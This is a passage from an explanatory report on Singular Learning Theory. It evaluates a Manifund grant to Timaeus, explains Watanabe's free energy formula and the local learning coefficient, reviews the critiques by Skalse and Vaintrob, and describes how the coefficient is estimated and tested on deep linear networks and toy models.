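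The result depends heavily on the 20% figure, which Manifund called conservative but didn't derive. It also includes the $52 million that Resolution may never receive. The table shows how the result changes.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Multiple, full $160 million | Value of Manifund's $143,000 | Multiple, $108 million base only | Value of Manifund's $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | $3.8 million | 18 | $2.6 million |
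| 20% | 53 | $7.6 million | 36 | $5.15 million |
| 50% | 133 | $19.1 million | 90 | $12.9 million |

The Timaeus grant would no longer pay back the whole regranting budget with a 10% share, and would fall just short with 20% of the base amount alone.

Manifund also left out dilution, the shrinking of earlier investors' stakes when a startup sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the stake from 2023 would have shrunk to about half its original size, and the multiple would have fallen from 53 to 27.

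A more basic problem is that the calculation measures how much money later donors gave. An investor in a startup can sell shares at a profit, but a nonprofit still has to spend its grant, and the research may turn out to be worthless. The multiple also rises when a large funder has more to give away, as Coefficient Giving did in these years. Using Manifund's own figure of $3.5 million for 2025, the same method would have given a multiple of about 6 at the end of that year. One grant then raised it to 53, and the funder offered no new evidence about SLT.

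Manifund's point was partly that it would like donors who spot good projects early to gain more influence over later spending, as successful investors do. Fundraising totals are easy to compare, but they don't measure how much difference a donor made. If Timaeus would have raised its later funding anyway, as Richardson thought likely, the regrantors mainly gave it a head start of several months, the value of which depends on what the researchers found.

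## What the mathematics predicts, and the dispute over generalisation

The case for funding SLT rests on its predictions, most of which come from a single formula of Watanabe's. The formula relates the weight a Bayesian learner gives to a solution to the solution's loss and its learning coefficient, λ. Deriving the formula takes only a few steps, and most objections to the theory concern one of those steps.

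### Counting good parameters

A statistical model has d adjustable parameters, and w is a setting of all of them. Given w, the model assigns a probability p(x|w) to every possible observation x. The loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the n observations seen so far, and L(w) is the same average over unlimited new data. All logarithms are natural.

The learner starts with a prior, φ(w), which is the weight it gives each setting before seeing any data. After n observations, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

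posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n L_n(w))

Small differences in loss have a large effect as observations accumulate. If one setting's average loss is 0.01 higher than another's, 1,000 observations reduce its weight relative to the other by a factor of about 22,000.

A single setting is just a point and has no weight of its own, so the posterior also depends on how many good settings lie close together. To count them, let K(w) be the excess loss, which is L(w) minus the lowest loss the model can reach. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose excess loss is at most ε. Watanabe proved that as ε shrinks towards zero,

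V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, and many settings remain even under a strict tolerance.

An example with two parameters, u and v, each between −1 and 1, shows how this works. If K = u² + v², the good settings form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. If K = (u + v)², only the sum matters, and the good settings form a diagonal strip with an area of about 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. If K = u²v², the loss is lowest wherever u or v is zero, and the good settings form a cross. Its area is 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is again 1/2, but the extra logarithm makes m = 2. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the same cross to introduce the subject to mathematicians.

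| Excess loss K | Good region | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Disc | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | Strip | 0.39 | 0.040 | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | Cross | 1.32 | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |

A hundred times stricter tolerance shrinks the disc a hundredfold, the strip about tenfold and the cross only about sixfold.

The cross also describes a very small deep network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, in the case where the correct output is always zero. A chain of ten such multiplications has ten parameters, but its λ is still 1/2, with m = 10.

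In a regular model, K looks like a sum of d squares near its minimum, so λ = d/2. Redundant parameters lower λ. It can also fall below half the number of directions that matter, because some valleys are flatter than a parabola. For K = u²v⁴, for example, λ is 1/4. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule. When K is a product of even powers like this one, λ is one divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of parameters with that exponent. For other functions, mathematicians first change coordinates until K has this form, then correct the rule for how the change stretches volumes.

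In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe λ as the number of extra bits of information needed to find a setting with half the excess loss, once the current setting is nearly optimal. The valley's overall size affects c but not λ.

The LLC applies the same definition inside a small ball around one solution w*, which must have the lowest loss in the ball. Researchers can use it to compare two solutions of the same network. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters, whereas many older measures of flatness change even under a simple rescaling of the weights.

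### The free energy formula

To find the total weight of a region, one adds up the posterior over all the settings in it. The free energy is the negative logarithm of that total, leaving out a normalising constant that is the same for every region:

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw

A rough argument shows how λ enters. Compared with the best setting in the region, a setting with excess loss K has its weight multiplied by about exp(−nK). This factor is close to one when K is far below 1/n and close to zero when K is far above it. The integral is therefore about exp(−n L_n(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which is c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) by the volume law. Taking the negative logarithm gives

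F_n ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

Watanabe's proof also has to handle the randomness of the sample, but it arrives at the same expression.

The first term is the total loss and the second is a penalty for complexity. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains the penalty by splitting the free energy exactly into the posterior's average total loss and the distance between the posterior and the prior. More complex solutions have a larger penalty because they require the posterior to move further from the prior.

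For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the penalty is (d/2) log n. This is the penalty on parameter count in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. Each parameter adds half of log n to the penalty, whether or not it is necessary. In a singular model, λ replaces d/2 as the coefficient of log n.

λ also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. If it averages the predictions of all settings by their posterior weight, its expected error on new data, beyond what is unavoidable, is about λ/n. A regular model with 1,000 parameters and 10,000 observations has an expected error of 0.05. A singular model of the same size with λ = 50 has an expected error of 0.005.

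*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula beyond ordinary prediction tasks by proving a version for agents that learn from rewards.

### When the preferred solution changes

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, applied the formula to separate regions of one network's parameter space. Most of the posterior weight sits in the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose solution A is simple and solution B is complex but more accurate. Leaving out the smaller terms, the learner favours A as long as

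n (L_A − L_B) < (λ_B − λ_A) log n

The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side in proportion to log n, so the learner must eventually switch to B. If the loss gap is 0.01 and the λ gap is 20, the switch happens when n / log n reaches 2,000, at about n = 19,800.

| Observations n | Cost of A's extra loss | Cost of B's extra complexity | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | A, by 128 |
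| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | A, by 84 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 40,000 | 400 | 212 | B, by 188 |

The margins are logarithms of odds, so the change is abrupt. The odds are roughly 90 to 1 for A about 500 observations before the switch, and roughly 90 to 1 for B 500 observations after it.

The constant terms can change when the switch happens. If A's region began with an extra advantage of 10, the switch would come about 1,100 observations later. Murfet told Filan that such terms were large enough to matter in his group's experiments on the toy network. The prior affects the constant, and Murfet speculated that a network's random starting weights might have a similar effect in training.

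### What this means for networks

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for a few models, so researchers can check their estimation methods against the right answer. The main examples are deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by one matrix after another. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their λ from the widths of the layers and the rank of the correct matrix (the number of independent directions it uses). Lau and colleagues applied this formula to random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ falls as networks get deeper, even though deeper networks have more parameters.

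Chen and colleagues calculated λ for some solutions of the toy network that stores more features than it has neurons. Their version has six features and two dimensions to store them in, so each feature is an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network drops the sixth feature, giving λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. In another, six arrows form a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is higher by 1.5 because the sixth arrow fixes two coordinates and a bias, each of which adds 1/2.

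The theory therefore makes two predictions specific enough for an experiment to refute. With more data, the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon. A variant of the pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss, 0.06180, so it should dominate only if the smaller terms strongly favour it.

The theory also predicts that when a learner switches from A to B, B is more accurate but more complex. If B were both simpler and more accurate, the learner would favour it from the start, and more data would not cause a switch. This is why, in Murfet's test, the LLC has to rise when the loss drops.

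When two solutions have the same loss, the theory favours the simpler one, which has the lower λ. If their λ values differ by 2, the odds in its favour after 10,000 observations are 100 million to one, ignoring smaller terms. A network could therefore reorganise itself while its loss stayed flat, and only the LLC would show the change.

Nobody can calculate λ for a language model or list the model's possible solutions before training. For these models, the theory predicts which way the LLC should move in a transition but not when the transition will happen, so they are a much weaker test of the theory than the toy network is.

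### What the theorems assume

The biggest assumption, and the one behind Hoogland's doubt, is that the learner is Bayesian. Researchers usually treat the area around each checkpoint as if it were part of a Bayesian model. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) says a growing number of experiments support this approach, but Wang and Murfet still call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

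Larsson (2026) made some progress on closing this gap in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, which studies gradient descent with random noise after it has reached the lowest possible loss. The noise makes the parameters wander among points with that loss, and Larsson found that they should drift strongly towards points with lower λ. For a loss of u²v⁴, the lowest-loss points form two lines: u = 0, where λ is 1/2 away from the crossing, and v = 0, where λ is 1/4. Parameters that start on the first line should wander until they reach the second and then stay on it.

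This is encouraging for SLT but not conclusive. Larsson derived the expected motion in the limit of a small learning rate, but didn't prove that noisy gradient descent converges to it. The noise in the model is equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise in SGD, which depends on the data. Larsson also analysed the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's λ comes from the loss on unlimited data.

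Another difficulty is that the LLC is defined only at local minima, but networks in training often slow down at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. Many parameter settings near a saddle have a lower loss, so the volume used in the definition doesn't shrink to zero as it should. Levine lists how to define the LLC at saddles as an open problem, even for deep linear networks.

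The formula also describes what happens as n grows without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed. For finite n, terms that become relatively small in that limit can still be large. In the chain of ten multiplications, with n = 10,000, λ log n is about 4.6, but (m−1) log log n is about 20. Murfet considers the usefulness of the limit an empirical question, and said in 2023 that the formula had worked surprisingly well for fairly small n in the toy network. He didn't know whether it would work as well for large language models.

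Watanabe also requires the loss to be analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU units have a kink at zero, so they can break this condition. In the toy network, the loss is analytic at many of the important solutions but not at those where the arrows form a square. A further assumption limits how much the loss on individual observations can vary near the best settings. This holds automatically if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

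### Skalse's objection

The best-developed criticism of SLT is Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had attended the SLT summit that June, accepted nearly all of this mathematics but argued that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. He wasn't much worried about the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning, because he thought the two were similar in practice.

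Skalse began by noting that a polynomial with 500,000 adjustable coefficients, fitted to 50,000 points, will usually predict very badly between them, whereas a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, will usually recognise new digits well. Redundant parameters can't fully explain the difference, because networks can often fit random labels too. They can therefore express functions that generalise badly, but training rarely produces them. Skalse concluded that networks must favour simple functions, and that a theory of generalisation has to explain why.

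Proponents of SLT had suggested that low λ explains generalisation. Skalse replied that a low λ means a function is easy for a particular model to represent, which need not make the function simple. He gave the example of a 15-parameter model that produces polynomials up to x⁴. The constant term is a product of five parameters, the coefficient of x is a product of four, and so on down to a single parameter for x⁴. Given the data point (1, 1), most people would guess a simple function, like the flat line y = 1. But the flat line requires five parameters to multiply to 1, while x⁴ requires only one parameter to equal 1, which leaves more ways to vary the rest. Skalse therefore argued that this model would favour x⁴, even though it satisfies SLT's assumptions.

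His calculation of λ isn't quite right. Each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, however many parameters go into it, so every polynomial in the family has λ = 5/2. The solutions differ in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the flat line. The settings that nearly produce x⁴ do fill more volume than those that nearly produce the flat line, but only by a factor that grows like (log 1/ε)⁴.

Lau and colleagues, responding to Skalse, give a simpler example that avoids this problem. Their model has one parameter, w, and mixes a simple function with weight w⁸ and a random lookup table with weight 1 − w⁸. At w = 0, the model gives the lookup table, small changes in w have almost no effect, and λ is 1/16. At w = 1, it gives the simple function, and λ is 1/2. This supports Skalse's main point, because the function with the lower λ is far more complicated.

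Skalse thought the same problem affected the theorem that a Bayesian learner's error is about λ/n, which he called "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because a learner can do well by the standards of its own prior and still do badly on the problems people care about. He preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. He argued that simple functions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings than complicated ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like picking a random setting that fits the data. He thought low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but that anyone who assumed this no longer needed SLT to explain generalisation.

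### Murfet's reply

In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, when the usual penalty on parameter count suggests it shouldn't. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from the gaps in its assumptions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people give them. He said SLT was far from answering this, because almost none of its results were specifically about neural networks.

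Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better. They still disagreed about how much SLT had achieved. Murfet argued that it had at least reduced the question about neural networks to a more precise one. For a single setting drawn from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is about

L_0 + (λ + ν)/n

where L_0 is roughly the lowest loss available. The other new quantity, ν, is the singular fluctuation. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) relates it to how much predictions vary across the posterior. One can then ask why neural networks have low values of L_0, λ and ν on natural data. Murfet said he didn't know much about the answer. Skalse agreed that the reduction was useful, but thought his own approach was closer to a solution.

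Murfet also accepted part of the criticism of how people had promoted SLT. He found nothing wrong in the text of Hoogland's introduction, but he called its title clickbait for promising that networks generalise because of "one weird trick". He had met people at the summit and elsewhere who believed SLT had solved the problem for neural networks, and wrote that messaging that misled them did "a disservice to the ongoing scientific work". Carroll was less apologetic about his own post, which had promised to explain why neural networks obey Occam's razor. He said almost nobody had heard of SLT when he wrote it, so he had been right to get readers' attention first and explain the details later.

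This concession was important for donors. Murfet wrote that he now saw the value of SLT in understanding phase transitions and the formation of structure, and that this understanding might eventually help explain generalisation. Skalse had already said that SLT might be useful for studying sudden changes in training. The exchange therefore removed one of the most attractive claims made for the theory, but hardly affected the agenda that Timaeus had just begun to raise money for.

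### Other replies

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that SLT ignores the map from parameters to functions. λ depends on that map, as well as on the prior and the true distribution. The polynomial example works only because λ depends on the map. Forré thought Skalse should have said that deep learning researchers were interested in questions other than those SLT currently answers. He is right about λ, but the general theorems hold whatever λ is, so the explanation still requires someone to work out which functions have a low λ in neural networks.

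Other commenters tried to supply this missing step. One pointed out that the parameters in Skalse's polynomial have much the same redundancies whichever function it represents, whereas a neural network has more when its function is simple. For example, the graph of a small ReLU network with one input is a line with several bends. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can change without changing the output. Another commenter considered a network of four neurons learning from data that three neurons could have produced. The spare neuron can take many different weights without affecting the result, which lowers λ.

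These arguments make a link between low λ and simplicity quite plausible. Skalse agreed that his polynomial was artificial, but noted that the argument about the spare neuron helps only if the real world resembles the functions that small networks produce. That seems likely for many problems, but it is a claim about the world that SLT can't prove.

Lau and colleagues came to a similar view, accepting that a preference for low LLC doesn't by itself explain a preference for simple functions. They suspected that neural networks might be special because their weights act more like the source code of a program than like dials that blend ready-made answers. If so, the LLC might measure something close to simplicity in general. They left this question for future work.

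Some public descriptions of SLT have been slower to change. FAR.AI hosts the recording of Hoogland's 2025 talk, and one summary of the talk on its website still says that SLT "explains why neural networks generalize". Another summary there says only that the theory seeks to understand and predict generalisation.

By 2026 Levine had turned part of the dispute into a problem that mathematicians could solve, about small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face with p hours. Some exact solutions use waves of a single frequency in each neuron, a method that people can read from the weights. Levine asks whether, among the exact solutions near one of these, all those with the lowest LLC also use a single frequency in each neuron. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden neurons. A proof would connect low LLC with an understandable mechanism, at least in this family of networks,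 while a counterexample would show that Skalse's problem isn't limited to artificial polynomials.

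## Tests on models with known answers

To test SLT's predictions, researchers need an accurate way to measure λ in a trained network. They can check a method's accuracy only on models simple enough for mathematicians to calculate the true λ.

### How to estimate the LLC

The standard method comes from Lau and colleagues. If a solution is simple, small changes to its parameters should barely raise the loss. The method therefore moves the parameters around at random near the trained solution and measures how much worse the network gets on average. For a network with trained parameters w* and n training examples, there are five steps:

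1. Start at w = w*.
2. Pick a random batch of training examples and record the network's loss on it.
3. Change every parameter slightly. The change combines a step that lowers the loss on the batch, a pull back towards w*, and random noise:

   Δw = (ε/2) [γ(w* − w) − nβ ∇L_batch(w)] + noise with variance ε

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and throw away the losses from the early part of the run.
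5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ:

   λ̂ = nβ (average loss − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

Steps 2 to 4 are stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. The result, λ̂, estimates the LLC.

The last step follows from a theorem by Watanabe. If a Bayesian learner weights its evidence by β = 1/log n, its average total loss is about n L_n(w*) + λ log n. Subtracting the first term and dividing by log n leaves λ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss per example gives a λ̂ of about 724.

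The theorem covers an ideal version of this procedure. Lau and colleagues replaced a small ball with a hard edge by a soft pull towards w*, and they used batches instead of the whole dataset. They conjectured that the soft pull gives the same λ for suitable values of γ, but didn't prove it. Using batches also removes the guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution, so the method's accuracy has to be checked by experiment.

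### Choosing the settings

| Setting | What it controls | Signs of a bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, ε | How far the parameters move at each step | Too small: the samples don't spread out, and λ̂ is too low. Too large: the loss spikes, and λ̂ is far too high or the calculation breaks down |
| Pull, γ | How far from w* the samples can spread | Too weak: the samples reach a region with lower loss, and λ̂ can become negative. Too strong: λ̂ hardly depends on the loss any more |
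| Number of steps | How long the samples have to spread out | Too few: the recorded loss is still creeping up at the end, and λ̂ is too low |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They recommend choosing it so that a stricter sampler would have accepted 90% to 95% of the steps. A lower acceptance rate is a sign of numerical error, which calls for smaller steps. Their appendix advises larger steps in that case, but this seems to be a mistake, since it contradicts their own explanation.

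Choosing the strength of the pull, γ, involves a similar compromise. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes setting it so that the samples cover the whole area around a solution without reaching neighbouring solutions. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10, but they used 100 for a small language model and for a network that reads handwritten digits. They also had to retune the settings for each model size. Researchers therefore have some freedom in how they measure the LLC, which is a concern in models where nobody knows the right answer.

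### Deep linear networks

The first tests of the method showed only that it gave the right λ for models with two parameters, and that repeated runs agreed with each other on a network with about two million parameters. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) judged that this wasn't enough to know whether the estimates were accurate for large networks. They therefore tested the method on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact λ.

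For example, a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs has 200 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 100. Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 50 if the correct matrix has full rank and λ = 42 if it has rank 2.

Furman and Lau generated hundreds of random networks, estimated λ̂ in each, and compared it with the formula.

| Approximate parameters | Layers | Widths | Sampling steps | Experiments |
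|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

They concluded that the estimates were accurate at every size, although they plotted the errors without giving numerical values. Some runs failed because the sampler became unstable. The estimates were also accurate when the researchers first trained the network with SGD, as one would in practice, instead of starting from a perfect solution. Lau and colleagues report the same experiments in a later version of their own paper, so the two papers should be counted as one piece of evidence. The LTFF supported Furman during the work, so this is one of the few results that can be matched to a particular funder.

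The agreement is a real test of the estimator because Aoyagi derived the formula by algebra, without sampling, and the answers differ greatly between networks of similar size. Furman and Lau chose one group of settings for each row of the table, and a few settings could hardly have produced dozens of different correct answers by luck. However, they had the correct answers available while learning to tune the sampler, unlike researchers working on other networks.

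However, this is a test of the measurement. It doesn't show that SGD prefers solutions with low λ.

Deep linear networks are also an easy case in one respect, because their λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. These experiments therefore never tested the estimator on valleys flatter than a parabola, where SLT is most needed.

### Nonlinear networks

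Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with a slower, more reliable sampler on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The two samplers gave almost the same λ̂ for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that using batches does little harm, though both samplers could be wrong. Furman and Lau acknowledged that nobody could check accuracy in nonlinear networks until mathematicians worked out more exact values.

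That is still mostly true. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on the LLC at singular solutions of some small nonlinear networks. An earlier formula didn't apply to those solutions, and in some cases it was far from the known answer. Researchers can use an upper bound to detect an estimate that is much too high, but not to confirm that an estimate is correct.

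Researchers can sometimes predict which of two networks should have the lower LLC. Lau and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with ordinary SGD and with entropy-SGD, a method designed to find regions of low free energy. They expected entropy-SGD to give a lower estimated LLC (λ̂), and across 80 runs of each method it did. Both estimates were around 1,000, in a network with 1.9 million parameters.

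### A harder benchmark

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) found a weakness in the earlier comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions of a deep linear network, but Furman and Lau had measured the LLC at randomly chosen ones. The true LLC there could be higher, so an estimate that was too low could have looked accurate. Hitchcock and Hoogland used newer mathematics to generate solutions whose LLC they could calculate, and tested five samplers on them.

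In the larger networks, plain SGLD, the sampler behind the earlier results, was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs broke down. It also gave values that were too low at the most singular solutions, though it was accurate at more typical ones. The best sampler overall was a version of SGLD that adjusts the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, in networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and was better at ranking solutions by their LLC. But it gave values that were too high at typical solutions, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They could only test typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating the exact answer takes too long in larger ones.

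The newer sampler also makes bad settings easier to notice. When Hitchcock and Hoogland ran it on a small language model with too large a step size, the calculation failed outright. Plain SGLD could return a believable but wrong number. Studies that used plain SGLD are therefore more trustworthy about large changes in the LLC than about its exact value.

It is still unclear why any of these samplers work. The usual proofs for SGLD require the slope of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the condition fails with two or more layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland also noted that the soft pull puts their experiments outside the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, and they called the success of the estimates an open theoretical problem.

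### The toy model of superposition

Researchers can test SLT more directly on the toy network that stores six features in two dimensions, because they can predict a phase transition and then check whether it occurs. Finishing this analysis was the first task in the 2023 Manifund proposal.

Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss has zero slope and training can stall. With six features, they know of 18 families of critical points: 15 kinds of square, two kinds of pentagon and one hexagon. Most of the squares differ in their biases, the constants that the network adds before its ReLU units.

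They first tested the Bayesian prediction. They generated ten datasets at each of a range of sizes, sampled from the posterior, and sorted the samples by number of corners. The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon at a dataset size of about 600. In the samples, the change occurred between 600 and 700. Below about 400, the sorting became unreliable, and the researchers warned against reading much into those results.

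The formula worked well here with only a few hundred examples, even though it describes the limit of infinite data. However, the network has only 18 parameters, and the learner was Bayesian.

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started some runs close to a square with high loss, to make transitions easier to see, and another 400 from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss fell in steps, levelling off between them at the losses of the critical points, and λ̂ rose at each drop. A typical long sequence went from one kind of square to another, then to a pentagon, then to the second kind of pentagon.

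None of the runs went from the pentagon to the hexagon, so the transition that the theory had predicted best in Bayesian learning never appeared in training. A Bayesian learner with 1,000 examples would be unlikely to stay at the second pentagon rather than move on to the hexagon. Unlike a Bayesian learner, SGD has to find a path to the new region, and the researchers suggested that it might make the transition with a low probability at each step.

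They therefore proposed a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every transition seen in training corresponds to a possible transition of the posterior, but the reverse need not hold. A training transition in which the LLC went down would refute the hypothesis. Murfet described this test when Timaeus launched.

The results support this hypothesis, but less strongly than they first seem to. Chen and colleagues found probable Bayesian counterparts for six of the eight training transitions they listed, and couldn't decide about the other two. Six of the eight transitions were between different squares, where the loss isn't analytic and some of SLT's theorems may not apply. At the most singular solutions, λ̂ was negative, which a true λ can't be, so the researchers relied only on the order of the estimates. The transition between the two pentagons is a cleaner case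 because the exact λ is known for both and rises as the loss falls.

In its first progress report, Timaeus wrote that structure forms in phase transitions in this model, and that these transitions "appear to be consistent" with the kind defined in SLT. That fairly describes what the researchers saw, but the theory didn't predict which transitions SGD would make, or when.

### Modular addition

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on interpretability, used the estimator on networks that learn modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic in Levine's problem. Such a network can memorise the sums it has seen or find a rule that works for every sum. On a clock with 100 hours there are 10,000 sums to memorise, but the rule is much shorter to write down. According to Vaintrob's post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, λ̂ tracked the description length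 of whichever algorithm the network had learned.

This is encouraging for using the LLC as a measure of complexity. Skalse worries that a low λ need not mean a simple function, but here the two seem to go together. Vaintrob, however, doesn't count this as evidence for SLT, and has made the most serious objection to how people interpret these experiments.

### Vaintrob's objection

Vaintrob accepts that training is roughly Bayesian and that, for any fixed network, Watanabe's formula becomes correct as the amount of data grows without limit. But he doubts that real networks are anywhere near that limit, for two reasons.

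Exact singularities are fragile. Suppose the loss around a solution is K = u⁴, so λ = 1/4. If a tiny error in the description of the data or the network changes this to K = u⁴ + 0.0001u², then λ becomes 1/2, as in a regular model, because the second term is larger whenever u is below 0.01. A learner would still behave as if λ were 1/4 until it had about a hundred million observations. With a thousand such parameters, the theorem would give a λ of 500, but an experiment with fewer observations would give about 250.

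Almost any approximation has this effect. A network that adds numbers on a clock face may only approximate the waves in the ideal solution, and computers store numbers with limited precision. Some redundancies, such as the rescaling of ReLU units, survive because they are built into the architecture, but Vaintrob thinks they are too small to explain the effects researchers measure. The theorem can therefore be true even if we can learn little about what it predicts for the real network from the singularities of an idealised solution.

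His other reason is the number of parameters. Watanabe's limit keeps this number fixed as the amount of data grows, but modern networks have millions or billions of parameters. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with some power of that number. Vaintrob calls the argument that SLT is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

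He concedes that such worst cases often don't occur in practice, so the objection depends on whether the formula fails in cases researchers can work out, and he gives two.

The first is modular addition again. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, describes a wide network by the overall distribution of its neurons instead of by each weight separately. Vaintrob cites a study that used it to make predictions about Bayesian learning of modular addition, and experiments confirmed them. To a first approximation, each neuron draws its incoming weights at random from the same distribution, and the network gets roughly the right answer because the errors of many neurons average out. The free energy then comes mainly from a fixed contribution per neuron, not from a singular solution. That contribution isn't a rational number, whereas λ in Watanabe's theory always is. The mean-field description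 holds up to dataset sizes that grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so in practice more data would not make SLT's description apply.

The second example, which Vaintrob finds especially damaging, is a linear network that must reproduce a matrix as the product of two others. Engineers similarly approximate a large weight matrix by two thinner ones to save memory. The behaviour of a Bayesian learner depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. If some are exactly zero and the rest are well above it, SLT gives the right answer once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value.

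In real weight matrices, the singular values fall off gradually. Vaintrob says most of them roughly follow a power law, i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the first value is 1, the hundredth is 0.16 and the thousandth is 0.06. The hundredth and the next differ by only 0.4%, so there is no natural point after which to treat the values as zero. Vaintrob compared the exact Bayesian answer with the answer SLT gives when the smaller values are set to zero. He found that SLT's answer was wrong even about how fast the free energy grows with n.

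He left out much of the mathematics. He also acknowledged that the second example might mislead, because the singular values that don't follow the power law may be the important ones, or because factorising a matrix may be a poor model of learning in general.

### What survives the objection

The successful tests all come from cases that Vaintrob would accept. The toy model of superposition has only 18 parameters and exact solutions. The deep linear networks in the 2025 benchmark have singular values that are either exactly zero or, because of how Hitchcock and Hoogland generated them, between about 0.37 and 2.7. Real weight matrices seem to lack this clean gap. A benchmark with power-law singular values would be a better guide to how the estimator behaves in practice, though its designers would have to compare λ̂ with the exact free energy instead of with λ.

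Vaintrob instead interprets the experiments in terms of thermodynamics. Physicists use free energy and heat capacity to describe systems with or without singularities. λ̂ is a kind of heat capacity, since it measures how much the average loss rises when one adds noise. Furman and Lau had made the same comparison, but they took λ to be the heat capacity at very low temperature, which corresponds to a very large dataset. Vaintrob thinks experiments measure something useful at a higher temperature, where the singularities needn't control the result.

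On this reading, the measurements are still valuable but support Watanabe's theorems less. Vaintrob praised several of Timaeus's results and hoped that singularities might still matter in a smaller set of variables than the weights. He mainly wanted researchers to stop assuming that singularities explained whatever they found.

Measuring λ̂ on increasingly large datasets could help decide between the two readings. If SLT's limit applies, λ̂ should settle at a constant value. If λ̂ keeps drifting over the range of sizes people use, the theorem doesn't explain the measurement, however useful it is. Vaintrob believes λ̂ doesn't even roughly level off in the cases of interest.

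## Experiments that followed small transformers through training

In their 2023 Manifund proposal, Hoogland and the other applicants said they believed that phase transitions dominate training and build a network's internal structure. They couldn't test this claim on the toy network, so they needed networks that learn something closer to language, even though nobody can calculate the solutions of such networks in advance.

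Researchers at or associated with Timaeus later released four studies of small transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. The largest transformer studied had about three million parameters. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads are components that pass along information from certain earlier tokens.

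### Stages in two small transformers

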